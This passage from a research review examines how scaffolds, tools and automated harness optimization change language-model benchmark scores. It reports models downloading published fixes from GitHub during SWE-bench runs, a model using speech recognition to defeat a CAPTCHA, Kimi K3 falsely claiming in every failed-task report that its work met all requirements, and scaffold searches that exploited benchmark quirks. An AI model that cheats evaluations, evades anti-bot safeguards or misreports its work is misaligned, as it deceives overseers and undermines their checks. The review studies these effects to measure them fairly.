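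*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) models pretraining and repeated sampling together, and measures success by pass@k. By that measure, a developer who expects to sample many times should train a smaller model on far more text than the usual recipes recommend. How much extra attempts help therefore depends on how the developer spent the training compute, so there may be no single ratio at which extra attempts substitute for training.

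### Learning a language from the prompt

Aschenbrenner's most striking example for long context was the model that learned to translate Kalamang from reference materials. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the example sentences and word pairs in the grammar book from those materials, with their English translations, from its explanations of how the language works. They then gave different parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family as the one Aschenbrenner mentioned. The scores below measure how closely a translation overlaps with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

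| Material in the prompt | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole grammar book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only its translated examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Only its explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five examples chosen for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English. The whole book was 3.6 points better for translation into Kalamang, but a statistical analysis traced this to vocabulary. Scores rose with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt, and the book's explanations had no significant effect beyond that. A specialized translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the book's example sentences, scored 34.2 into Kalamang after about an hour of training on one graphics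 processor. It did less well into English, scoring 28.6.

The last row of the table weakens the case that long context was the crucial aid. Eight hundred well-chosen tokens helped more than the entire book with translation into Kalamang, and nearly as much with translation into English. The model's own ability in this task was mostly to imitate translated examples.

The result also bears on the onboarding problem, because a new employee has to learn from explanations, such as a company's rules, as well as from past cases. In this experiment the model made little use of the explanations. On other tasks, it was best at recognizing ungrammatical sentences and labeling the parts of words when Aycock and colleagues condensed the grammar into a list of standard features, such as word order, and added the examples. This improved on the examples alone by at most about 3 percentage points.

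*CL-bench* (2026) tests learning from context on a much wider range of tasks. Its 1,899 tasks involve specialist knowledge, invented rule systems, unfamiliar procedures and conclusions drawn from data. Experts wrote them so that a model can't rely on pretraining. When the researchers removed the accompanying material from 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1, then the best model on the benchmark, solved only 0.9%. Nearly every success on *CL-bench* therefore depends on the accompanying material, across many subjects.

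A longer context window would not raise these scores much. The material averages 10,400 tokens and never exceeds 65,000, a small part of a million-token window. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve methods for making better use of the material gave limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt. The study also traced 95.5% of the requirements for a good answer to the task or its material, and 71.6% to an explicit statement there, so models were evidently missing information they had already been given. For the onboarding problem, this suggests that window size stopped being the main limit some time ago, and that learning reliably from the material in the window is a separate skill.

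### A computer as a tool

The tools in the 2023 survey mostly helped with the tasks they were made for. A calculator improved arithmetic. A method for looking up similar text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 43 on one dataset and almost none on two others. A web browser gave a gain of about 13 on questions that need long factual answers, after fine-tuning that used roughly 0.01% of the pretraining compute.

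A general-purpose computer might help more widely. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) tested this by comparing models with and without a code sandbox, an isolated virtual computer on which a model can run programs, manage files and use a command line. The researchers chose tasks outside programming and gave the models no additional training. Strong models improved in every domain tested, by up to 15.5% in mathematics and 14.4% in following instructions.

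This comparison fits Aschenbrenner's picture best of those here. Nobody had tailored the sandbox to the tasks, and it contained no answers. The models had to recognize that a program could help with a problem that wasn't about programming, and then write it, using knowledge already in their weights. The sandbox did add the ability to run the program exactly, as with the calculator, and this probably explains much of the gain in mathematics. In instruction-following tasks, a model could, for example, use a program to check whether a draft met a word limit, because language models count words unreliably without a tool.

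A model with the sandbox also works over many turns, reading the result of each command before choosing the next, while a model without it answers directly. Some of the improvement may come from those extra rounds of computation. The benefit was consistent only for strong models, so using the sandbox well evidently takes skills that weaker models lack.

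## The same scaffold compared across models and tasks

Two of Aschenbrenner's examples involved scaffolds. GPT-3.5 with a simple scaffold beat GPT-4 without one on HumanEval, and Devin's scaffold raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench from about 2% to 14–23%. Each example comes from one benchmark, so it can't show whether the same scaffold would help other models or help with other tasks. Later studies tested this by running several models in each of several scaffolds.

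### The essay's two coding examples

A month after the essay appeared, *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) retested three published scaffolds for HumanEval and compared them with much simpler methods. The scaffolds run the model's program on example tests that come with the problem. If the program fails, they have the model debug it, reflect on the mistake or explore alternatives. One simpler method, called retry, asks the same model again, up to five times, until a program passes the example tests. Another, called warming, does the same while gradually making the model's choice of tokens more random.

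With GPT-4, retry solved 92.0% of the problems and warming solved 93.2%. None of the three published scaffolds was significantly more accurate than warming, although two cost over 50% more to run and the third cost over 50 times more. Debugging and reflection therefore added no measurable accuracy beyond what a few fresh attempts achieved. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether such methods would help on harder problems, such as those in SWE-bench.

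GPT-4 produced the correct programs from its own weights within a few attempts, which suggests that the scaffold released existing ability. But the scaffold also ran tests and used the results to reject programs, and few office tasks come with tests like these. The essay also compared a model that had this aid with GPT-4 without it, although GPT-4 could have used retries too.

The SWE-bench example is harder to interpret. A model without a scaffold can't open a project's files or run its tests, so some of Devin's gain must have come just from being able to do those things. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) credits a scaffold called SWE-agent with first showing that redesigning the interface between model and computer could substantially raise SWE-bench scores without changing the model.

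Strong models now need very little of this design. The scaffold mini-SWE-agent gives a model a command line and no other tools, and doesn't trim the conversation when it gets long. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. It solved 93.1% of 391 tasks, and 37 of the 45 hardest, which they tested separately. Devin attempted different tasks, but that is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 14–23%. Since mini-SWE-agent is so simple, the improvement must have come mainly from better models, including their post-training.

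Access can also raise scores for reasons unrelated to ability. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

### How far one model's score can move

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93.1% and 95.1% in three scaffolds, so the spread seems to have shrunk from 29 points to 2.

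Much of that shrinkage occurs because a model that already solves 93% of the tasks can gain at most 7 points. Comparing the share of failures eliminated is fairer. The better setup eliminated about 44% of the older model's failures, and the best scaffold eliminated about 29% of the newer model's. The studies also used different kinds of scaffolds, since Liu and Han compared finished products and Pimpale and colleagues compared weak elicitation with strong.

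Recent models still show sizable gaps between scaffolds on benchmarks with more room for improvement. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the 4.9 points separating the six leading models in the standardized scaffold.

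The largest gaps come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, it compared SWE-agent, which specializes in software repair, with a general-purpose scaffold. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the general scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower with the general scaffold.

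These gaps are more likely to have arisen because the general scaffold hindered the models than because software repair requires a scaffold full of specialist knowledge. If it did require one, an employer would need a new scaffold for every kind of job, and a single drop-in worker would be a long way off. But mini-SWE-agent does very well with hardly any specialist machinery. Liu and Han cite a striking case from another study, in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A drop of 34 points can therefore be due more to a poor connection to the benchmark than to the model or a need for specialist help.

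### Several models in several scaffolds

Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. The third had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out. Starace published his predictions before collecting data, so he could not choose a hypothesis to suit the results.

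He predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold, and the Claude models followed this pattern on the easier questions. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for the small Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, leaving out runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's service. On harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest Claude model gained the most from a better scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points. He also predicted that planning first would help with questions about attached files, but it didn't.

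The 28 points can't all be credited to planning. ReAct came with a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace used a statistical model to estimate that these two scaffolds multiplied Opus's odds of success by about 3.3 and 3.6 compared with ReAct. They organize the work differently but have the same tools, so the tools may explain much of their similar advantage. All five models also ran with their reasoning mode off, contrary to the original plan. A separate planning stage may help less when a model already reasons before acting.

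A larger comparison found that changing the scaffold can reverse which of two models scores higher. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks, and added two scaffolds made by the models' developers. The table gives the results for two of the models on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead, in points |
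|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | −17.5 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | −30.2 |

Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so some of these differences are chance. Liu and Han measured the effect of chance by rerunning the same model in the same scaffold. On their 45 hardest tasks, a repeat typically changed 13% of the outcomes, which would be about 8 tasks in 63. Claude's lead in OpenHands is only 5 tasks and could easily disappear in a second run. GPT's lead of 19 tasks in PI is much harder to explain by chance. The evidence is firmer that the gap between the two models depends heavily on the scaffold, whether or not Claude is really ahead in OpenHands.

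The best scaffold also changed with the benchmark for four of the five models. Only Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did best in the same scaffold, openJiuwen, on all three benchmarks. Models didn't always do best in their developer's scaffold either. GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in Codex, which is made by OpenAI. Model rankings are sometimes more stable. In *RefCraft* (2026), GPT-6 Astra stayed ahead of Kimi K3 in all three scaffolds on 32 web design tasks, although the paper's figures for the spread don't match the ranges it reports.

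Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 software tasks, and the scores varied 7.8 times as much between scaffolds as between models. That ratio depends on what they chose to compare, since they picked models with nearly equal leaderboard scores and built scaffolds ranging from one without retries or checks to one with many safeguards. Three of their six ranking reversals also depend on a half-point lead, which is one outcome in 200.

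Liu and Han put seven models in three widely used scaffolds and found much smaller effects. On their 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered about as many outcomes as repeating a run did. Averaged over four models on the larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code gives the model many more tools and instructions. Among the exceptions, Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode, apparently because some of its answers reached a length limit and OpenCode didn't let it continue.

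These results are compatible. A mature scaffold gives a capable model what it needs for ordinary software repair, and further engineering adds little. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain for a fixed model but nearly doubled its token use. Large differences appear when part of the scaffold suits a particular model badly, and they are more common on unfamiliar or very long tasks.

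### A timeout and a reminder

Li and colleagues read the records of individual runs to find out why a scaffold suits one model and not another. One task required moving text in an image. Kimi K3 wrote a script for GIMP, an image editor, but left out the command that closes the program, so GIMP waited for input indefinitely. The PI scaffold sets no time limit on commands by default, so the script kept running until the run ended at the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, a time limit stopped the same kind of command after 300 seconds and returned an error. The model then identified the missing command, checked the image and finished after 11 minutes.

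This case comes close to what Aschenbrenner meant by a removable limit. The error message reported that the command had taken too long, but not why or what to do about it, so the diagnosis came from the model's weights. Across the pairs of runs that the researchers coded, the model itself initiated 180 of 192 responses to signs of failure. GPT-6 Astra needed less help from the scaffold because it set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI, and it got its best results on two of the three benchmarks with PI's small set of tools.

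An even smaller aid changed the result on another task. GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, and asked the user to solve it. Two scaffolds ended the run there. openJiuwen twice sent a standard message to continue working, after which the model installed a speech recognizer, transcribed the audio version of the test and completed the task. The message contained nothing about speech or CAPTCHAs, so it must have released an ability the model already had. Releasing it may not have been desirable, since stopping to ask a person may have been the right response. openJiuwen sent the message on 9 of GPT's 120 tasks in that benchmark, and it made this kind of difference only once.

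Reminders helped much less with judging finished work. Li and colleagues examined 45 tasks that Kimi K3 failed in openJiuwen. In 35 of them the model ended with a report, and in every report it claimed that the work met all the requirements. openJiuwen had prompted the model to check its work again on most tasks, but these prompts didn't decide the outcome in any matched pair the researchers read.

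In one of the failures, the model had to design a game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. It compared frame 40 of its output with frame 60 of its simulation, found no mismatches and declared success. After the reminder, it spent seven more turns repeating the same faulty test. The final image had 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. In another scaffold, Kimi K3 fixed the remaining defect and passed, so it was able to do the task. A general instruction to check again didn't reliably get it to use that ability.

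### Models trained to suit one scaffold

A model can also do badly in a new scaffold because its training took place in another one. Kuaishou's KwaiKAT team describes three forms of this overfitting in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026):

- **Format:** the model gets used to one way of writing its tool calls, and more of them fail when the scaffold expects another.
- **Context structure:** it relies on the order in which the scaffold presents earlier messages and results, and does worse when the order changes.
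- **Control flow:** it relies on the scaffold to tell it when to reflect and when to stop, and plans poorly without those cues.

The report doesn't measure these effects, but other studies suggest they can be large. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from a single scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while base models varied far less. Li and colleagues cite reinforcement learning experiments in which the same model gained 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its developer's scaffold, and 22.6 points in Codex. The model may already have known Qwen Code's conventions. If so, much of the larger gain came from learning to use Codex rather than from becoming a better programmer.

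This training fits the model to the surrounding software and has little to do with the benchmark. It complicates both sides of the unhobbling argument, because a model may be more capable than its low score in an unfamiliar scaffold suggests, and a high score in a familiar scaffold may not carry over to the software a customer uses.

KwaiKAT's remedy is to vary tool formats, context and control flow during training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, took a similar approach to training and tested the resulting model in eight configurations of six scaffolds. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports scores from 65.5% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and from 84.1% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Even the lowest DeepSWE score was well above the previous model DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 54.4%, so the improvement didn't depend on one favorable scaffold.

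That is good evidence that a model's skill can carry over between scaffolds, but weaker evidence that varied training was the cause. Testing the cause would require a comparison with the same model trained in only one scaffold. Some scaffolds may also suit the model poorly, since mini-SWE-agent beat OpenCode by almost 9 points in DeepSeek's tests on DeepSWE. With the same model, however, Liu and Han found OpenCode 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on their 45 hardest tasks.

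Training a model in a mixture of scaffolds doesn't always help. In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning in one scaffold, and then in a mixture of that scaffold and Claude Code. The mixture lowered its average success from 49.0% to 46.7% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, and raised it from 22.5% to 23.3% on a software benchmark. They had more success when they generated alternative scaffolds automatically and used them only for tasks the model always failed in its usual one. The gains persisted after the model returned to its usual scaffold, so it had learned to do without some of the extra support.

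### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

The clearest evidence that scaffolds can affect performance comes from models small enough to run on a laptop. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold built for such models. Gemma4:e2b, a model of about 2 billion parameters, scored 0.821 out of 1 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three other scaffolds. Of its 54 runs in those three, it scored zero in 31 and stopped within two minutes in 53, although it had at least 90 minutes. Mingbird checks the files the model has produced and rejects a claim to be finished if the checks fail. On separate tasks, turning off most of these controls lowered scores by 0.152, and putting the same instruction in the prompt didn't make up for the loss.

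Wang and Huang argue that larger models provide this control themselves. The good results of strong models with only a command line fit that claim, but Kimi K3's mistaken reports show that models can start falsely claiming to have finished again when the tasks get harder. If so, better models will need less support on today's tasks, but support will still matter on the new tasks that developers keep giving them.

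Zhang and colleagues think better models will still depend on the scaffold, because a model can't correct an error that the scaffold never reports. This is true of a command that has already hung. But a model can prevent some of these failures. GPT-6 Astra habitually sets its own time limits, which makes up for the scaffold's lack of one.

Comparing scaffold effects between strong and weak models can mislead. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5's score varied by 27 points across the four scaffolds in the table, while the much weaker DeepSeek V4 Pro's varied by 6. But DeepSeek V4 Pro solved at most 6 of the 63 tasks in any scaffold, so its score had little room to vary. The same is true of a model that solves nearly every task.

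A fairer test would give each model tasks that it solves about half the time, repeat every run, and use scaffolds that connect properly to the benchmark. If the gaps between scaffolds stayed as large with each new generation of models, that would be strong evidence against the view that scaffolds are becoming less important. Starace's result for Opus 4.7 and the 27-point spread for Claude Opus 5 are already some evidence against it, but Starace's result mixes differences in tools with differences in structure, and the 27-point spread comes from single runs.

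## Where the gains of automatically optimized scaffolds come from

People designed most of the scaffolds discussed so far. Researchers now also have models write and revise scaffolds, hoping that a model can find and fix what holds it back without human help. But an automatic search keeps whatever changes raise the score, including those that exploit quirks of the benchmark unrelated to ability.

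In each round of the search, an executor, the model that does the work, attempts a set of search tasks with the current scaffold. An editor, which may be the same model or a stronger one, then reads the records of those attempts and changes the scaffold's prompts, tools, memory or code. After several rounds, the program keeps the version that scored highest on the search tasks. The executor's weights stay the same throughout.

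When an optimizer keeps the version of a scaffold with the highest score, that score is partly luck. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The highest score will then be about 3 points too high on average, even though no edit helped. Testing the chosen version on new tasks removes this error.

### Evidence that the gains carry over

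One of the best-known searches, *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-5.4 both to attempt the tasks and to edit the scaffold. Its system, AHE, started from a scaffold whose only tool was a command line. Over ten rounds on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. The editor had to predict which tasks each change would fix. About a third of these predictions were correct, five times the rate for random guesses, so the editor had diagnosed some of the failures correctly. It was much worse at predicting which tasks a change would break.

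The finished scaffold also helped other models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 51.7% to 61.8%, and every other model and reasoning setting gained at least 2.3 points. But these tests used the same 89 tasks as the search. A note in the scaffold about how to solve a particular task would help any model that read it, so the gains show that the scaffold works across models, but not whether it helps on new tasks. When Lin and colleagues tried it on SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more tasks out of 500, although the model used 12% fewer tokens.

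Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compass*, provide better evidence of transfer to new tasks. They searched for a scaffold using 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and tested it on the other 450. With its thinking mode off, GPT-5.4 improved from 51.6% to 60.4% on the held-out tasks, solving about 40 more. With a scaffold from AHE's search, it reached 54.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in the search, improved from 70.2% to 73.6% with the *Harness Compass* scaffold.

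Their system forbids edits that mention a particular task, test or file, and prompts the editor to consider whether a change would still help with a software library it has never seen. This rule alone raised the held-out score to 58.4%. Adding the executor's reports of problems with the scaffold improved the score on the search tasks but lowered the held-out score to 55.8%. The held-out score rose to 60.4% only after the researchers added a step that merged useful edits and discarded redundant or task-specific ones.

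*MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, which also adapts its scaffold to each new task by looking up similar cases from the search. On 18 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.722 in Codex and 0.806 in the new scaffold. The difference is about one and a half tasks, averaged over repeated runs and reported without a confidence interval. Six other models gained 0.098 on average. On benchmarks outside the search, the gains were small and uneven. The largest was on MMMLU, a multiple-choice test, where the score rose from 0.818 to 0.879, consistent with 27 and 29 correct answers out of 33. The next largest was on SWE-Bench Pro, where the rise from 0.706 to 0.765 could be a single task out of 17.

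*Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested office, legal and other professional work. Its system revises the scaffold for each task as it arrives, without knowing whether any attempt was correct. It runs the task, tries two edited scaffolds, combines the changes that seem to have helped, and runs the task once more. GLM-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash improved on all three benchmarks in both scaffolds tested, by up to 11.8 percentage points. On one job, Gemini had failed to compare figures across its source files or to reopen its finished documents. Edits that made it do both raised its score from 43.1 to 77.8. However, each task takes four runs, so the comparison with a single run in the original scaffold includes the benefit of extra computation.

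### Dividing a gain into three parts

A higher score on the search tasks may come from shortcuts, extra computation or a better scaffold. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, measure these separately by running two more versions. One is the new scaffold with its detected shortcuts turned off. The other is the original scaffold with enough extra computation to match what the new one uses, for example through repeated attempts. An AI agent proposes both versions and a person reviews them. The gain then divides into overfitting (O), test-time scaling (T) and a remainder (G):

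> O = new scaffold − new scaffold without shortcuts
>
> T = original scaffold with extra computation − original scaffold
>
> G = new scaffold without shortcuts − original scaffold with extra computation

Each term is a difference between two scores, and the three add up to the whole gain.

In one experiment, the search raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks.

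| Part of the gain | How they measured it | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | Turned off a warning about large patches | 3 | 23% |
| T | Gave the original scaffold three attempts per task, up from two | 3 | 23% |
| G | Calculated what was left | 7 | 54% |

The warning appeared when a patch added at least 12 lines, deleted at least 8 or repeated itself. The editor based this on the search tasks, where correct fixes were usually short, but other projects may need long ones. The remaining gain came from features such as a message telling the model that its last command hadn't changed any file. Such a message is useful in any programming job, and the model still has to work out what went wrong.

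These parts resemble the three explanations of a gain used throughout the unhobbling debate. O measures fitting, and T measures added computation. G includes release, but also information the scaffold supplies, such as the message about unchanged files, and any fitting the audit missed.

Ding and colleagues repeated the analysis with 11 executors, three search systems and four benchmarks. Of 25 combinations, 21 had a statistically significant gain on the search tasks. On average, overfitting explained 54% of those gains and extra computation 14%, leaving 32% that neither explained. The average shares differ between benchmarks.

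| Benchmark | Significant gains | O | T | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulator) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (finding many creative connections) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 results, so the overall figure of 54% depends heavily on how many experiments the researchers ran on each benchmark. If the four benchmarks counted equally, overfitting would explain 44% and extra computation 22%. Neither way of averaging gives a good estimate for a new kind of work.

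### A program that never called the model

The most extreme result came from ALFWorld, a simulated home where a player must complete tasks such as finding a tomato, heating it and putting it on a table. A Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters completed none of the 50 search games in its original scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as editor, expanded the scaffold's code from 66 lines to 503, and the success rate rose to 100%. The new program contained a table of where 47 kinds of object are likely to be and recipes such as using the microwave for anything that needs heating. It chose every action by fixed rules and never called the language model.

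The score therefore gives no information about the Qwen model, which could be removed without changing the result. The program was also fitted to the simulator in a way that a held-out test didn't reveal. It succeeded in 93.3% of 120 new games, including types of chore absent from the search, because the simulator's rules and layouts were the same. Ding and colleagues suggest that the editor may already have known the benchmark from its own training.

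In LiveMath, 21 of the 35 search questions included an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and this option was always the right answer. All three search systems found this pattern, which also held in the test questions. With one of the resulting scaffolds, the 0.8-billion-parameter model correctly answered all 53 test questions that included such an option, but only 22 of the other 71.

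Whether a rule counts as a shortcut is partly a matter of judgment. A rule to heat food with a microwave is sensible in a real kitchen, and a robot's designer might want it. It counts as overfitting here because the program relied on the simulator's exact wording and a fixed list of objects, and would fail without them.

### Why the remainder is an upper bound

The audit can turn off only the shortcuts it finds and can separate from the rest of the scaffold. Gains from any other shortcuts stay in G. G can also include gains from picking a version that scored best by luck, which the audit can't remove because no particular line of code causes them.

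Two results on SWE-bench confirm that a large G doesn't guarantee a better scaffold. Qwen3.6-27B gained 8.3 points on the search tasks and Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 12.5. The audit found no shortcuts or extra computation, so G was 100% in both cases. But on 50 held-out tasks, both models did worse with the optimized scaffolds than with their original ones.

Choosing the final version on separate validation tasks improved the held-out score in 10 of 16 experiments and reduced it in 6. Even then, the gain on held-out tasks was smaller than the original gain on the search tasks in 14 of the 16.

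### Spending the same budget on more attempts

A search makes many attempts at every task, so a fair comparison should give simpler methods as many attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made such a comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark AHE used. They allowed five attempts or rounds per task and averaged the results for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

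| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| AHE's search for one shared scaffold | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A scaffold revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The column without tests shows results when the model had to judge its own work. In the other column, the benchmark's tests guided the revisions, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed. The search did worse than simply repeating attempts in both conditions. With tests, a single attempt with AHE's best shared scaffold succeeded 69.7% of the time, only 2.1 points more than with the original scaffold. Most of the rise to 79.0% therefore came from having several attempts.

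Wang and colleagues also looked for transfer by searching on 45 tasks, choosing a version on 10 others and testing it on the remaining 34. The average score stayed at 63.2%. One model gained 1.2 points, one lost 1.4 and one didn't change. Each task is worth almost 3 points, so the test could have missed a modest improvement, but it found no evidence of a large one. Allowing ten rounds didn't help either.

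When the editor revised scaffolds for individual tasks, many of its changes recorded facts the executor had learned by trial and error, such as which version of a program to install. These facts saved time on the next attempt at the same task, but a capable agent could often rediscover them within one run, and they rarely helped with tasks that were difficult for more fundamental reasons.

The results were very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. Wang and colleagues let the model revise its scaffold during each of 25 games and compared it with the same model in a fixed scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, relative gains of 79% and 81%. Nearly half of Claude's gain came from keeping notes, and the rest from letting it also write its own tools and instructions. In one game, GPT-5.6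 Terra misread small symbols and cleared only one level in 1,415 moves. Once it could write a tool to compare the symbols pixel by pixel, it completed all six levels in 256 moves.

As with the code sandbox, the knowledge needed to write the tool came from the model's weights, and running the tool added exact computation. Budgets were less closely matched than on Terminal-Bench, because the game was limited to 2,000 moves and running a tool didn't count as a move. Part of the gain may therefore come from more computation per move. On five other long games with a 12-hour limit, revising the scaffold raised Claude's average score by 13% and GPT-5.4's by 8.5%.

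### Whose ability a scaffold expresses

An editor stronger than the executor can put its own knowledge into the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking strong models to build scaffolds for GPT-5.4 mini. The strong models used 195 labeled questions from four benchmarks about what people in a story know, believe or want. On the full set of about 3,900 questions, the best scaffold raised average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91.

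The improvement came mainly from moving work out of the small model. The scaffolds sorted questions by benchmark, enforced the answer format and used ordinary code for much of the reasoning. For instance, code can track who was in the room when someone moved an object and work out where each person thinks it is. Qian and colleagues found that such rules could fully exploit the structure of the questions on one benchmark. Encouraging the small model to reason longer contributed much less.

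GPT-5.4 mini can do these tasks with the scaffold, but the rise to 0.91 is weak evidence of what GPT-5.4 mini could already do. This case resembles the calculator example, except that a stronger model wrote the calculator after seeing sample problems. One could test where the ability comes from by running the same scaffold with a much weaker executor. If the score hardly changed, most of the ability would have to come from the scaffold. The most extreme version of this test removes the executor entirely, and the ALFWorld program still works without one.

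The evidence for latent ability is better when the same model edits the scaffold and does the tasks. In a separate experiment by Xu and colleagues, five models from GLM-5 to Claude Opus 5 edited their own scaffolds, and all improved on all three professional benchmarks. The instructions and programs they added came from their own weights, although the method also ran each task about eight times. A model can still fit its own scaffold to a benchmark, however. When Claude Opus 4.8 edited its scaffold for LiveMath, the audit attributed the entire gain of 48.6 points to the recurring answer option.

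A scaffold written by a stronger model can still be useful. A company could pay once for a strong model to write software that lets a cheap model do a routine job thousands of times. But the strong model's ability limits what the pair can do, and the cheap model's gain isn't evidence that it had hidden intelligence.

### Why the transfer results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from mixing results on new tasks with results on the tasks used in the search. AHE's 7.3-point gain and its gains with other models were all measured on tasks it had searched on. On a different benchmark, it gained 0.4 points, which is close to the zero gain that Wang and colleagues found.

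Zhang and colleagues' gain of 8.8 points still needs an explanation, since they measured it on 450 new tasks. One likely reason is that they turned thinking off, because a model that plans and checks its own work has less need of a scaffold that makes it do so. In a bare command-line scaffold, GPT-5.4 solved 51.8% of SWE-bench Verified in their tests and 75.2% in those by Lin and colleagues, who set its reasoning to high. Their other settings may have differed too, but thinking seems to have added about 23 points. The best automatic scaffold added about 9, which left the model well below its score with thinking and only a command line.

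AHE's results fit this explanation. Its search added 3.1 points on new tasks with thinking off, and little or nothing in the two tests with thinking on. The rule against task-specific edits probably also mattered, because it was the main difference between AHE's 54.7% and the 58.4% that Zhang and colleagues reached with that rule alone. They didn't give the original scaffold extra attempts in their main comparison, so some of the 8.8 points could come from more computation.

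The gains also depend on the kind of task. Terminal-Bench needs little beyond a command line, and strong models already know how to use one. In an unfamiliar game, what a model learns on one level is useful on the next, and a tool written for that game doesn't have to work anywhere else. Similarly, much of what a new employee learns in the first month applies only to that company. An agent that improved its scaffold on the job could therefore be valuable even if none of the improvements carried over to other employers.

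Games, however, give frequent and reliable feedback, while an office worker may not learn for weeks whether a report was any good. The improvement that Xu and colleagues achieved without access to correct answers suggests that a model can make some progress from its own records. When they reused lessons from one set of professional tasks on another, scores were higher than when starting from an empty library, by 0.6 points on coding tasks, 0.5 on web tasks and 2.9 on office tasks.

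## Unfamiliar games with and without added software

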